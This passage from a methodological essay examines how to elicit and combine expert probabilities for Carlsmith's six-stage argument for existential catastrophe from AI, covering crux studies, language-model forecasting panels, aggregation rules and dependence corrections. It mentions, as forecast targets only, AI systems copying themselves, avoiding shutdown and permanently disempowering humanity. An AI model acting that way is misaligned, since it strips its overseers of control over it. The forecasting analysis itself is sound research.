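Few scored forecasts bear on stages 3 to 5. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised both, but these ratings describe what a system could do, and stage 3 also depends on what it would try to do. The overestimate of public concern could matter for stage 5. If forecasters generally expect people to become alarmed sooner than they do, they may also overestimate the chance of a strong response to a disaster. But the overestimate of concern comes from a single question, which is too little evidence to change anyone's probability.

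Analysts can also pair questions to test how well experts judge dependence. For example, they can ask for the probability that AI revenue doubles in a year, then ask again on the assumption that METR's task length at least triples. This would test whether an expert understands the link between stages 1 and 2, but it wouldn't test their understanding of any link between alignment failures and a loss of control.

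In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Picking the most accurate short-run forecasters would therefore not have favoured either higher or lower estimates of risk. This doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant, because the 38 questions covered many subjects besides AI and nobody knows which long-term estimates are right.

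### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find the questions whose answers would most change their minds. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, calls these questions cruxes. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were specialists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

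The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

Stage 1 explains almost none of this gap. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow, including how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

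One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while its absence would make the worried group less worried. The institute expects the answer to close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

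Otherwise, the worried group's highest-ranked cruxes tended to concern alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking. Seed questions about economic effects and many measures of AI capability are the easiest to write, but they were weak cruxes for both groups.

A finding can raise a sceptic's probability many times over only if the sceptic considers that finding unlikely. A person's probability today should equal the average of what it would be after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is. If someone at 0.12% gives a dangerous finding a 10% chance, it can raise their probability to 1.2% at most, because 10% × 1.2% is 0.12%. If the same person says the finding would move them to 5%, they must give it at most a 2.4% chance.

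An analyst can't add up the effects of several cruxes, because the institute did not ask how strongly they depended on each other. It expects, for example, that evidence of power-seeking is more likely if AI can build and deploy other AI systems. If two cruxes nearly always resolve together, learning how the second resolved adds little information. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. People who follow their peers may move together without any new evidence about AI, so their later agreement is less informative than it seems.

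### When an early stage resolves

Suppose everybody comes to agree that APS systems are possible and affordable. If the experts gave each later probability assuming that the earlier stages had happened, the analyst changes the first probability to 100% and keeps the rest. In the two-worlds example, this raises the total from 29.6% to 49.4%. An analyst who had only the marginal probabilities and left the other four at 60% would get 13.0%.

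The experts could not know in advance how and when the stage would happen, and these details may reveal more about a shared cause. Suppose an expert puts Carlsmith's stage 3 at 60% if APS systems arrive before 2035 and at 30% if they arrive later, because developers would have more time to work on alignment. She gives the early date a one-in-three chance, so her overall estimate for stage 3 is 40%, the same as Carlsmith's. If the systems arrive early, she should raise it to 60%. With Carlsmith's other values unchanged, the total probability becomes 11.9%, compared with 7.9% if the analyst only sets stage 1 to 100%.

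An early arrival might change stages 4 and 5 as well, so the analyst should tell the experts what happened and survey them again. It would help if the first survey had asked for separate answers for early and late arrival, before anyone knew which would occur. Carlsmith's 2022 increase can't replace the second survey, because he didn't give new stage values with it.

LEAP gives some idea of how much people change their forecasts as evidence comes in. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale whose top level is as important as the rise of humans. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20, while the public's average barely changed. The superforecasters had started lower than the experts, so the two groups ended closer together. The question didn't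 measure whether anyone also changed their view of alignment or human control, so an analyst would have to ask about those separately.

### Panels of language models

Repeating a survey after each new development is expensive, so some analysts may use language models instead. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gave a model five expert personas, such as a malware researcher and an intelligence analyst. The personas follow the Delphi method, and the model writes the summary they see between rounds.

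Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy using single rounds of estimates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one published success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Using the average of the remaining systems as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' accuracy fell sharply when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the estimates relied on information the models already had about those systems and benchmarks. The panels' ranges were less reliable and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

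Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies of human experts. In one, two human panels' estimates of how much AI would help someone develop malware differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of the panels by 5.0 points, and Opus by 12.8. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models' median forecasts of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. The models generally agreed with people on quantities close to known figures and diverged on distant or open-ended ones. Stages 4 to 6 of a path to AI catastrophe are also distant or open-ended.

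Changing the persona affected the estimates less than changing the model did. When the panels repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after discussion. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after discussion. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, and their agreement after discussion is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

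The ransomware study also found a mistake that most personas shared. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. When asked about the amount paid, four of the five personas on each model started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. If the analyst then multiplied by the chance of payment, the 30% would count twice. This is the same error as using a marginal probability where the chain rule requires a conditional one. Stating the condition largely fixed the answers.

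Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may still do poorly on staged estimates. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the same questions. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than the top ten, so a bigger panel of models isn't necessarily better. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and a staged estimate consists almost entirely of conditional questions. The best AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as people do, perhaps because they learned from what people wrote.

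An analyst who uses language models should run several different ones, keep their first-round answers and count all the personas on one model as a single expert. Language models are probably most useful for testing questions before the human survey begins. If four out of five personas misread a question about a conditional probability, the analyst can reword it.

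## Combining the experts' answers into one estimate

Experts' stage probabilities form a table with a row for each expert and a column for each stage. An analyst can multiply along each row and average the products, or average each column and multiply the averages. The order matters when experts who give high probabilities at one stage tend to give high probabilities at others. For Carlsmith's reviewers, multiplying first gives 11.2% and averaging first gives 5.6%.

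### Nine complete reviews

Nine of the twelve published reviewers gave a number for all six stages. Soares answered a condensed version, and Wallace and one anonymous reviewer each left a stage blank. The last column of the table shows the overall probability each reviewer stated, which did not have to equal the product of their stage probabilities.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
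|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
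| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| **Mean** | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| **Median** | 65% | 80% | 65% | 63% | 50% | 90% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Four simple rules give four different totals, and leaving out the highest or the lowest reviewer changes all of them.

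| Rule | All nine | Without Kokotajlo | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the reviewers' products | 11.2% | 7.1% | 12.6% |
| Product of the stage means | 5.6% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Median of the reviewers' products | 3.5% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Product of the stage medians | 9.6% | 6.5% | 10.9% |

The estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland and others, accounts for 43% of the mean of the products. His and Lifland's estimates together account for 73%. If either had declined the invitation, the panel's headline figure would have been much lower.

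With medians, the order has the opposite effect. Multiplying the stage medians gives 9.6%, while the median of the reviewers' products is only 3.5%. A single low answer can make a reviewer's product small, and the reviewers gave their low answers at different stages. For example, Anonymous 1 gives 10% at stage 4 and Garfinkel gives 15% at stage 3. The stage medians leave out most of these low answers, so the 9.6% comes from a combination of probabilities that none of the nine reviewers gave.

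### How the weights shift along the chain

Suppose the analyst thinks one of the nine reviewers has the right probabilities but doesn't know which one, and so gives each a weight of one ninth. If stage 1 happens, Anonymous 1, who gave it 90%, should gain weight relative to Aschenbrenner, who gave it 25%. The weights should shift in the same way each time another stage happens, so after the first four stages have happened, each reviewer's weight is proportional to the product of their probabilities for those stages.

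| Stage | Plain mean | Mean with updated weights | Combined weight of Kokotajlo and Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 22% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| 4 | 58% | 66% | 44% |
| 5 | 53% | 74% | 59% |
| 6 | 84% | 94% | 71% |

The updated means multiply to 11.2%, exactly the mean of the nine products, so multiplying each expert's probabilities before averaging does the updating automatically. Averaging first gives Thorstad a full ninth of the weight at stage 5, where his estimate is 0.5%. But stage 5 is reached only if stage 3 has happened, and he gave stage 3 a 0.1% chance.

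The argument depends on treating the reviewers' answers as rival hypotheses about the world. If the reviewers differ mainly in temperament, the occurrence of an early stage is poor evidence about whose later estimates are right. In the earlier example of two experts who say 90% and 30% throughout, the truth might lie midway between them at every stage. Averaging their answers at each stage and then multiplying the averages would then give the correct total. The analyst has to judge how much of the disagreement comes from different views of the world and how much from different habits in giving probabilities.

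### Shared outlooks are not dependence between events

The LessWrong argument about omitted routes, described earlier, also includes an analysis of the reviewers' answers, which converts them to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and calculates the correlation between every pair of stages. Of the 15 correlations among the six stages, 13 were positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

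The author advised readers to put almost no trust in this figure, for three reasons. The 15 correlations come from the same few people, so they are not independent. Even if chance rarely produces such a result, it doesn't follow that this one probably wasn't due to chance. The author also wondered whether the post would have included an unfavourable result.

The treatment of Soares's answers also affects the correlations. He gave 95% for stages 2 and 3 together and 95% for the remaining three, and the author split each figure evenly across its stages, which gives him at least 97% at all five. Among the nine reviewers in the table, ten of the 15 correlations are positive. If the answers were independent, ten or more would be positive about 15% of the time. Adding Soares with these split values raises the number of positive correlations to 14.

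The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence that some people give higher estimates whatever the question. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapon use. Those events could share some causes, but a general outlook on how fragile civilisation is seems more likely to explain such a broad pattern. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source.

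The difference between 5.6% and 11.2% does not measure how strongly the stages depend on each other. Each reviewer's answers already account for any dependence that reviewer recognised, and nobody asked the reviewers for the unconditional probabilities that would reveal it.

### A survey that mixed people's answers

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow surveyed 42 people about Carlsmith's argument, for an essay contest on AI risk. He recruited them through LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, and 14 described themselves as experts to some degree. He changed the stages to fit the contest by dropping the 2070 deadline, assuming that somebody builds advanced AI, and adding a stage to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to destroy humanity.

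Froolow borrowed his method from a study of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when there should apparently be many. For each of 5,000 simulated experts, he drew an answer to each stage separately. One simulated expert might combine Alice's view of incentives with Bob's view of alignment and Carol's view of whether humans could contain a hostile system. He then multiplied each simulated expert's six answers together.

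Froolow multiplied together a typical answer for each stage and got 18.7%. The 5,000 products had an arithmetic mean of 9.6%. Their geometric mean of odds, found by averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability, was 1.6%. About half the products were below 3%. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and that his respondents' community had been overestimating it.

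The arithmetic mean did not require a simulation, because when draws are independent, the average product approaches the product of the average answers. A commenter pointed this out, and Froolow got 9.7% when he multiplied the stage averages. His 9.6% is therefore the figure to compare with the 5.6% from Carlsmith's reviewers.

Another commenter suggested that Froolow compare the mixed products with the products of real respondents to test whether people's answers to different stages were related. If the answers were unrelated, mixing them should make no difference.

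| Froolow's survey | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the columns would not match perfectly in any case. Froolow concluded from the comparison that correlation might have lowered his result by about half. He thought this was too large to ignore but not large enough to invalidate the method when people's uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

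The arithmetic mean better shows how much correlation matters here. The geometric mean of the probabilities is the same whether or not the analyst mixes the experts' answers, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts vary together. The geometric mean of odds, which Froolow preferred, behaves almost the same way when most products are small, so it barely reflects the correlation his critics were asking about.

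### Aida and Bjorn

Froolow's critics illustrate the problem with two people. Aida gives 10% at each of six stages, and Bjorn gives 99%. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn. The average of these two results is 47%, which makes sense if one of them is right and the analyst can't tell which. The geometric mean of their odds gives 0.4%.

Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.6%. Most of the simulated experts agree with Aida on two to four stages and with Bjorn on the rest. But two people who differ so consistently probably have different models of the world. The commenter also said that an analyst who learns Bjorn was wrong about stage 1 should trust his later answers less. The table above shows this updating.

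Froolow called this the strongest objection to his essay, but reported that the correlations between his respondents' answers were mostly modest and concentrated in one stage. He also preferred a combined estimate of 0.4% for Aida and Bjorn, because the average stays close to 47% whether Aida says one in a million or one in a hundred. Above all, he wanted people to look at the whole distribution, since a single number doesn't show that one of them expects safety and the other disaster.

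This last point has some merit. If a home-buyer learns that a house has either a 1% or a 50% yearly chance of fire, depending on which electrician wired it, the buyer should obviously find out who did the wiring. A buyer told only the average chance wouldn't know to check. Similarly, a funder who sees a panel split like Aida and Bjorn might pay for research into what divides them before spending on anything else.

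But the funder still needs one probability for decisions that can't wait, and 1.6% is hard to defend for that purpose. In Froolow's own results, 7.6% of the simulated experts put the risk above 35%. If each simulated expert were equally likely to be right, that group alone would contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the combined probability.

Using the geometric mean of odds can also lead you to turn down a good bet. Suppose you win if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and you don't know which. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the average probability of 25% gives an expected gain of $5, so you should play. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9%, which implies an expected loss of $11.

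### Fitting a curve to the disagreement

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, which builds probabilistic models of arguments about AI, turned Carlsmith's six stages into an interactive model. Users can enter their own probabilities, or select reviewers and set their weights. For each stage, the model can also fit a bell curve to the reviewers' log-odds and draw values from it. The team calls the spread of this curve "meta-uncertainty" because it describes a range of opinions about a probability. The model draws the six stages independently, which sets every covariance between them to zero, though the team acknowledges that the true values probably aren't zero.

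The team started with Carlsmith's own values and gradually widened the probability distributions around them. With no spread, the total probability is 5%. With a wide spread, the median of the simulated totals falls to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changes.

When stage probabilities are uncertain, the median of their product can fall well below its mean. Suppose two stages are each equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 60%, independently. The four possible products are 4%, 12%, 12% and 36%. Their mean is 16%, the same as for two stages known to be 40%, but their median is 12%. With six such stages, the mean is about 0.41%, again the same as if each were known to be 40%, but the median is only 0.17%. Low probabilities can make a product many times smaller, but no stage can go above 100%, so most of the products are small and a few large ones raise the mean.

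The mean stays nearly constant because every covariance in the identity given earlier is set to zero. MTAIR's mean falls slightly because the team held each stage's median fixed while widening the curve. Widening a curve in log-odds pulls the mean probability towards 50%, and four of Carlsmith's six values are above that. Positive covariance would raise the mean, so the nearly constant result depends on the assumption of zero covariance and doesn't show how uncertainty affects the real risk.

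The fall in the median depends on how the analyst frames the problem. If humanity must solve six problems to survive, and the chance of solving each is uncertain, wider distributions for those chances lower the median probability of survival and so raise the median risk. Because being less sure of the numbers can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, the MTAIR team considers the apparent reduction in risk an illusion and says that decisions should be based on the mean.

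The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns the probability that there are no other civilisations. If a coin flip decided between ten billion other civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. Wider uncertainty about the factors does make that outcome more likely. In Froolow's simulation, by contrast, each number being averaged is already a probability of catastrophe, so the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean.

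### Choosing a rule

Once the analyst has one overall probability from each expert, the main options are to average the probabilities or to average the log-odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%.

The main argument for averaging log-odds is that very low probabilities can carry information. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider says 1 in 1,000. The average probability is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider had said 1 in 10,000. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same point about logarithmic pooling, the general form of the method, which treats an expert's low probability for an outcome as informative.

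Averaging log-odds has also worked better on ordinary forecasts. On about 850 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it gave a Brier score of 0.116 (lower is better), compared with 0.122 for averaging probabilities and 0.121 for taking the median. Log-odds also did better in a study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. But the gaps are small, and 850 questions can't show which method is better when one expert says 40% and another says one in five million.

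A third argument for averaging log-odds is that the result is the same whether the analyst averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, then learn something that doubles the odds. Their new estimates are 18% and 67%, which average 42%. If the analyst averages the original probabilities first, getting 30%, and then doubles the odds, the result is 46%. Averaging log-odds gives 40% in either order. But an analyst who treats the experts as rival hypotheses should also shift weight to the one who found the new evidence less surprising. That shift raises the 42% to 46%, so averaging probabilities also gives the same result in either order.

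One objection to averaging log-odds is that it always treats a tiny probability as real knowledge, when it may reflect only overconfidence. Suppose two surveyors inspect a holiday flat, and one puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50% while the other puts it at one in ten trillion. Averaging log-odds gives about one in three million, but few people would sleep there on the strength of that estimate. For Carlsmith's reviewers, the method gives 1.3% with Thorstad included and 5.2% without him, so one person out of nine cuts the result by three-quarters.

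Logarithmic pooling has another drawback for staged estimates: the result can change with how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives the first outcome 75%. If the analyst merges the other two outcomes into "anything else", the first gets 68%, although neither expert's probability for it has changed. A path with six stages can end in seven ways, by failing at any of the six or by reaching catastrophe, so the analyst would have to decide whether to pool over all seven or just over catastrophe and no catastrophe. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives the same chance of catastrophe either way.

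Averaging also has some theoretical support. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied how badly an average can do when an adversary chooses what the experts know. Without restrictions on that knowledge, no method offers a useful guarantee. If each additional expert's information adds less than the last, averaging does substantially better than picking one expert at random. An analyst who also knows the prior (the probability one would give before hearing from any expert) can do better still by moving the average further from it. This corrects for the fact that experts who share some background information all lean towards the prior.

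An analyst should probably not adjust the combined estimate away from a prior, because nobody knows the right prior for AI catastrophe, and the prior determines whether the adjustment raises or lowers the estimate. Increasing the distance between the reviewers' 11.2% and the prior by a fifth lowers the estimate to 3.4% if the prior is 50%, but raises it to 13.2% if the prior is 1%.

The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so a few misreadings or careless answers have little effect on it. However, the median of the nine products would still be 3.5% even if the top four reviewers were certain of catastrophe. Trimming is a compromise that drops only the most extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each stage, his geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers had pulled his original estimate down considerably.

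If different specialists judge different stages, the analyst has to multiply the stage means, and should say that this assumes no link between, for example, which engineer is right about alignment and which political scientist is right about governments. Multiplying stage medians is hard to justify, because the result matches neither the typical expert's total nor the probability one should bet on.

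For most decisions, the best estimate comes from multiplying each expert's stage probabilities together and taking the mean of those products, published with every row of the table. This treats each expert's answers as connected, and it gives the right probability if each expert is equally likely to be right. The mean depends heavily on the highest few answers, so the analyst should also report the median and the mean without the expert with the highest product. If the analyst has enough seed questions to set performance weights, each weight applies to an expert's whole row.

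### When the product and the direct answer differ

The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the median answers Good Judgment's superforecasters gave in September 2022, before discussing the questions, and in May 2023, after discussing them.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
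| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median direct answer for the whole path | – | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters ended up giving higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three stages and much lower ones to the last three. Carlsmith regards stage 6 as largely a matter of ethics, where a forecasting record counts for less. Replacing the superforecasters' stage 6 probability with his 95% would raise the May product to 0.5%.

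In May the direct answer was five times the product, but in September the product was three times the direct answer. A simple bias towards low products, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, could explain the May gap but not the September one.

Carlsmith published each person's answers for the September figures. Eighteen of the 21 superforecasters gave usable numbers for every stage and for the whole path. For 13 of them, the direct answer for the whole path equals the product of the stage answers, allowing for rounding. The median of the 18 products is 0.20%, and the median of the 18 direct answers is 0.25%. Nearly all of the gap between 0.9% and 0.3% therefore comes from multiplying medians.

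Medians can also create a gap in the other direction. Suppose three people judge two stages. One gives 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% for both. Both stage medians are 20%, so their product is 4%. But the three people's own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%, even though nobody has made a mistake. A similar effect could explain the May figures, but the final answers of individual forecasters are not public, so outsiders cannot check. Some forecasters who joined later may also have answered only some of the questions.

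Two of the September superforecasters did give direct answers far above the products of their stage probabilities. One had a product of 0.4% and a direct answer of 15%, and the other had 0.007% and 5%. Both direct answers match the person's answer for stage 5, disempowerment given the earlier stages. That could be a coincidence, but they may have lost track of which conditions applied to which question. An organiser could have emailed them to find out. Their two answers raise the average direct answer of the 18 to 2.6%, compared with 1.6% for the average product.

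Of the nine reviewers, only Kokotajlo has a large gap between the product of his stage probabilities (44%) and his stated overall probability (65%). The arithmetic of medians can't explain it, since these are one person's answers. He may have conditioned too little on earlier stages, and he raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry in his review. Or he may have counted catastrophes that skip a stage, which the reviewers' overall figures could include. He also argued for at least some deference to pessimists, which could have raised his overall figure without changing his stage probabilities.

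An interviewer could work out what each explanation implies and ask him which comes closer to his view. Suppose every catastrophe he has in mind requires APS systems, to which he gives 77%. If poor conditioning is the whole explanation, the probabilities of his other five stages should multiply to 84%, not 57%, so they should average about 97% instead of 89%. If omitted routes are the whole explanation, catastrophe must have a 64% chance in futures where somebody can build APS systems but a later stage fails.

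An analyst can build these checks into the survey:

- **Arithmetic of medians.** Compare each expert's product with the same expert's direct answer. If they agree row by row, the gap comes from how the analyst combined the answers.
- **Omitted routes.** Ask for the chance of a catastrophe in which at least one stage doesn't happen. Adding it to the product should give the expert's probability of catastrophe by any route.
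- **Poor conditioning.** Ask the expert to explain how the earlier stages came about, then ask about the next stage again. If the answers rise and the gap closes, the original stage probabilities were too low.

The direct question put to the superforecasters covered only worlds where all six stages happen, so omitted routes should not have affected their answers unless they misread it. If none of these checks closes the gap, the error may be in the direct answer, because people tend to overestimate the probability of conjunctions. In that case the analyst should report both figures for that expert.

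Comparing answers to differently worded questions is a weaker check. The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% estimate for Carlsmith's path. But the AGI questions allow another 130 years for the catastrophe and don't require it to pass through a trillion dollars of damage. They also concern a different kind of system, since the same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of existing by 2070, twice the chance they gave AGI.

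## Testing how far dependence and miscalibration move the total

Carlsmith's six stage probabilities multiply to 5.1%. That total is right if each probability is accurate and conditional on the earlier stages having happened. An analyst can drop one of these assumptions at a time and recalculate to see how far the total moves. The tests need only a spreadsheet and work on any staged estimate.

The tests for dependence apply only if the experts may have failed to condition on the earlier stages. If the experts did condition on them, the tests would count the dependence twice. Carlsmith meant his values as conditional probabilities, so applying the tests to them shows how the total would change if he had conditioned badly or not at all, and doesn't give a corrected estimate.

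### Bounds for six stages

Suppose a panel had given the same six numbers (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) in answer to unconditional questions. The limits for two stages extend to six:

max(0, P₁ + P₂ + … + P₆ − 5) ≤ P(all six) ≤ min(P₁, P₂, …, P₆).

The six values add up to 3.85, so the lower limit is 0%. The upper limit is 40%, the lowest of the six. Dependence could therefore raise the 5.1% by a factor of up to 7.8 or reduce it to zero.

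A few good conditional answers narrow this range. If the analyst asks about the first three stages again with the conditions spelled out, and the experts give Carlsmith's values, the joint probability of those stages is 20.8%. The total can't exceed that, whatever the experts meant by their last three numbers.

Logical relations between stages can also narrow the range. If stage 5 (disempowerment) never happens without the first four stages, a marginal probability of 40% for stage 5 is also the joint probability of the first five. Stage 6 has at most a 5% chance of not happening, so the total must lie between 35% and 40%. An expert who finds that absurdly high must have meant the 40% as a conditional probability, so this calculation is a quick way to check how someone read the questionnaire.

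### Dependence levels from nuclear engineering

The bounds don't show what a moderate amount of dependence would do. Engineers who study reactor accidents have a rule for this, because an operator who has just made one mistake is more likely to make another. The rule belongs to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published as a handbook. The analyst picks a level of dependence *d* and raises the probability *p* of each later error to

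*p* + *d*(1 − *p*).

This moves *p* 1/20 of the way towards certainty for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate dependence and 1/2 for high dependence. In Carlsmith's chain, stage 1 stays at 65%, and high dependence raises stage 2 from 80% to 90% and stage 3 from 40% to 70%.

| Level of dependence | *d* | Total by the THERP rule | Total by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 6.2% | 6.9% |
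| Moderate | 1/7 | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| High | 1/2 | 23.1% (incoherent) | 22.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 65% (incoherent) | 40% |

The 23.1% can't be right because, at the high level, the first three stages would have a joint probability of 65% × 90% × 70% = 41%, which exceeds stage 3's marginal probability of 40%. The contradiction appears once *d* passes about 0.48. With complete dependence, the rule gives 65%, far above the upper limit.

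The rule fails here because it doesn't account for how likely the first event was. An example in the NRC's handbook has a similar problem. One error has a 1% chance and the next has 0.1%, but high dependence gives the pair a joint probability of 0.5%, five times the chance of the second error. The handbook avoids a contradiction by defining the 0.1% as the chance of that error for a task considered in isolation, which can be lower than its overall chance. An analyst who has asked for the overall chance of a stage can't resolve the problem this way.

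The result also depends on which stage comes first, although a joint probability is the same in any order. With high dependence, the result is 17% when Carlsmith's stage 3 starts the chain and 29% when stage 6 does.

Mixing avoids both problems and is just as easy to calculate. The analyst assumes that in a share *d* of possible futures the stages overlap as much as their marginal probabilities allow, and that in the rest they are independent. The total is then

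(1 − *d*) × 5.1% + *d* × 40%.

Every stage keeps its marginal probability in both groups of futures, so no value of *d* produces a contradiction. The last column of the table gives the results.

Neither method determines which level of dependence to choose. The handbook recommends a higher level when tasks are close in time or place, when they serve the same function, or when the people doing them have similar training and status. An analyst unsure between two levels should take the higher one. For AI, one might similarly assume more dependence between failures at the same company, or of two copies of the same system, than between failures years apart in different countries.

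The handbook also attributes all the dependence to the immediately preceding task. In the two-worlds example, the correct probabilities rise from 60% at the first stage to 89% at the last, but the THERP rule raises every stage after the first to the same figure, which is 80% at the high level. The total is then 24.6%, below the correct 29.6%. Even the high level can therefore be too low for a long chain with one strong shared cause.

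The three intermediate values of *d* have little justification. The handbook calls them interim values, which its team chose because they gave believable results for the usual range of operator errors. The team first tried values of about a quarter, a half and three-quarters, but low dependence then gave results too far above those for no dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, say the values never had a documented technical basis, although engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

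Yang and Park estimated *d* from the mistakes of students running a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero. Dependence seems to vary a great deal from pair to pair, but these estimates are a poor guide to its average.

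THERP recommends calculating conditional probabilities from data, or judging them directly if that isn't possible, and using its own rule only as a last resort. IDHEAS, a newer NRC method, drops the fixed formula. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next task, then re-estimates the probability of the next failure under those circumstances. For a staged estimate of AI risk, that means going back to the experts with a better conditional question. THERP's levels are useful mainly when the experts are no longer available, or when a reader wants to test someone else's published numbers.

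### Shifting every stage in log-odds

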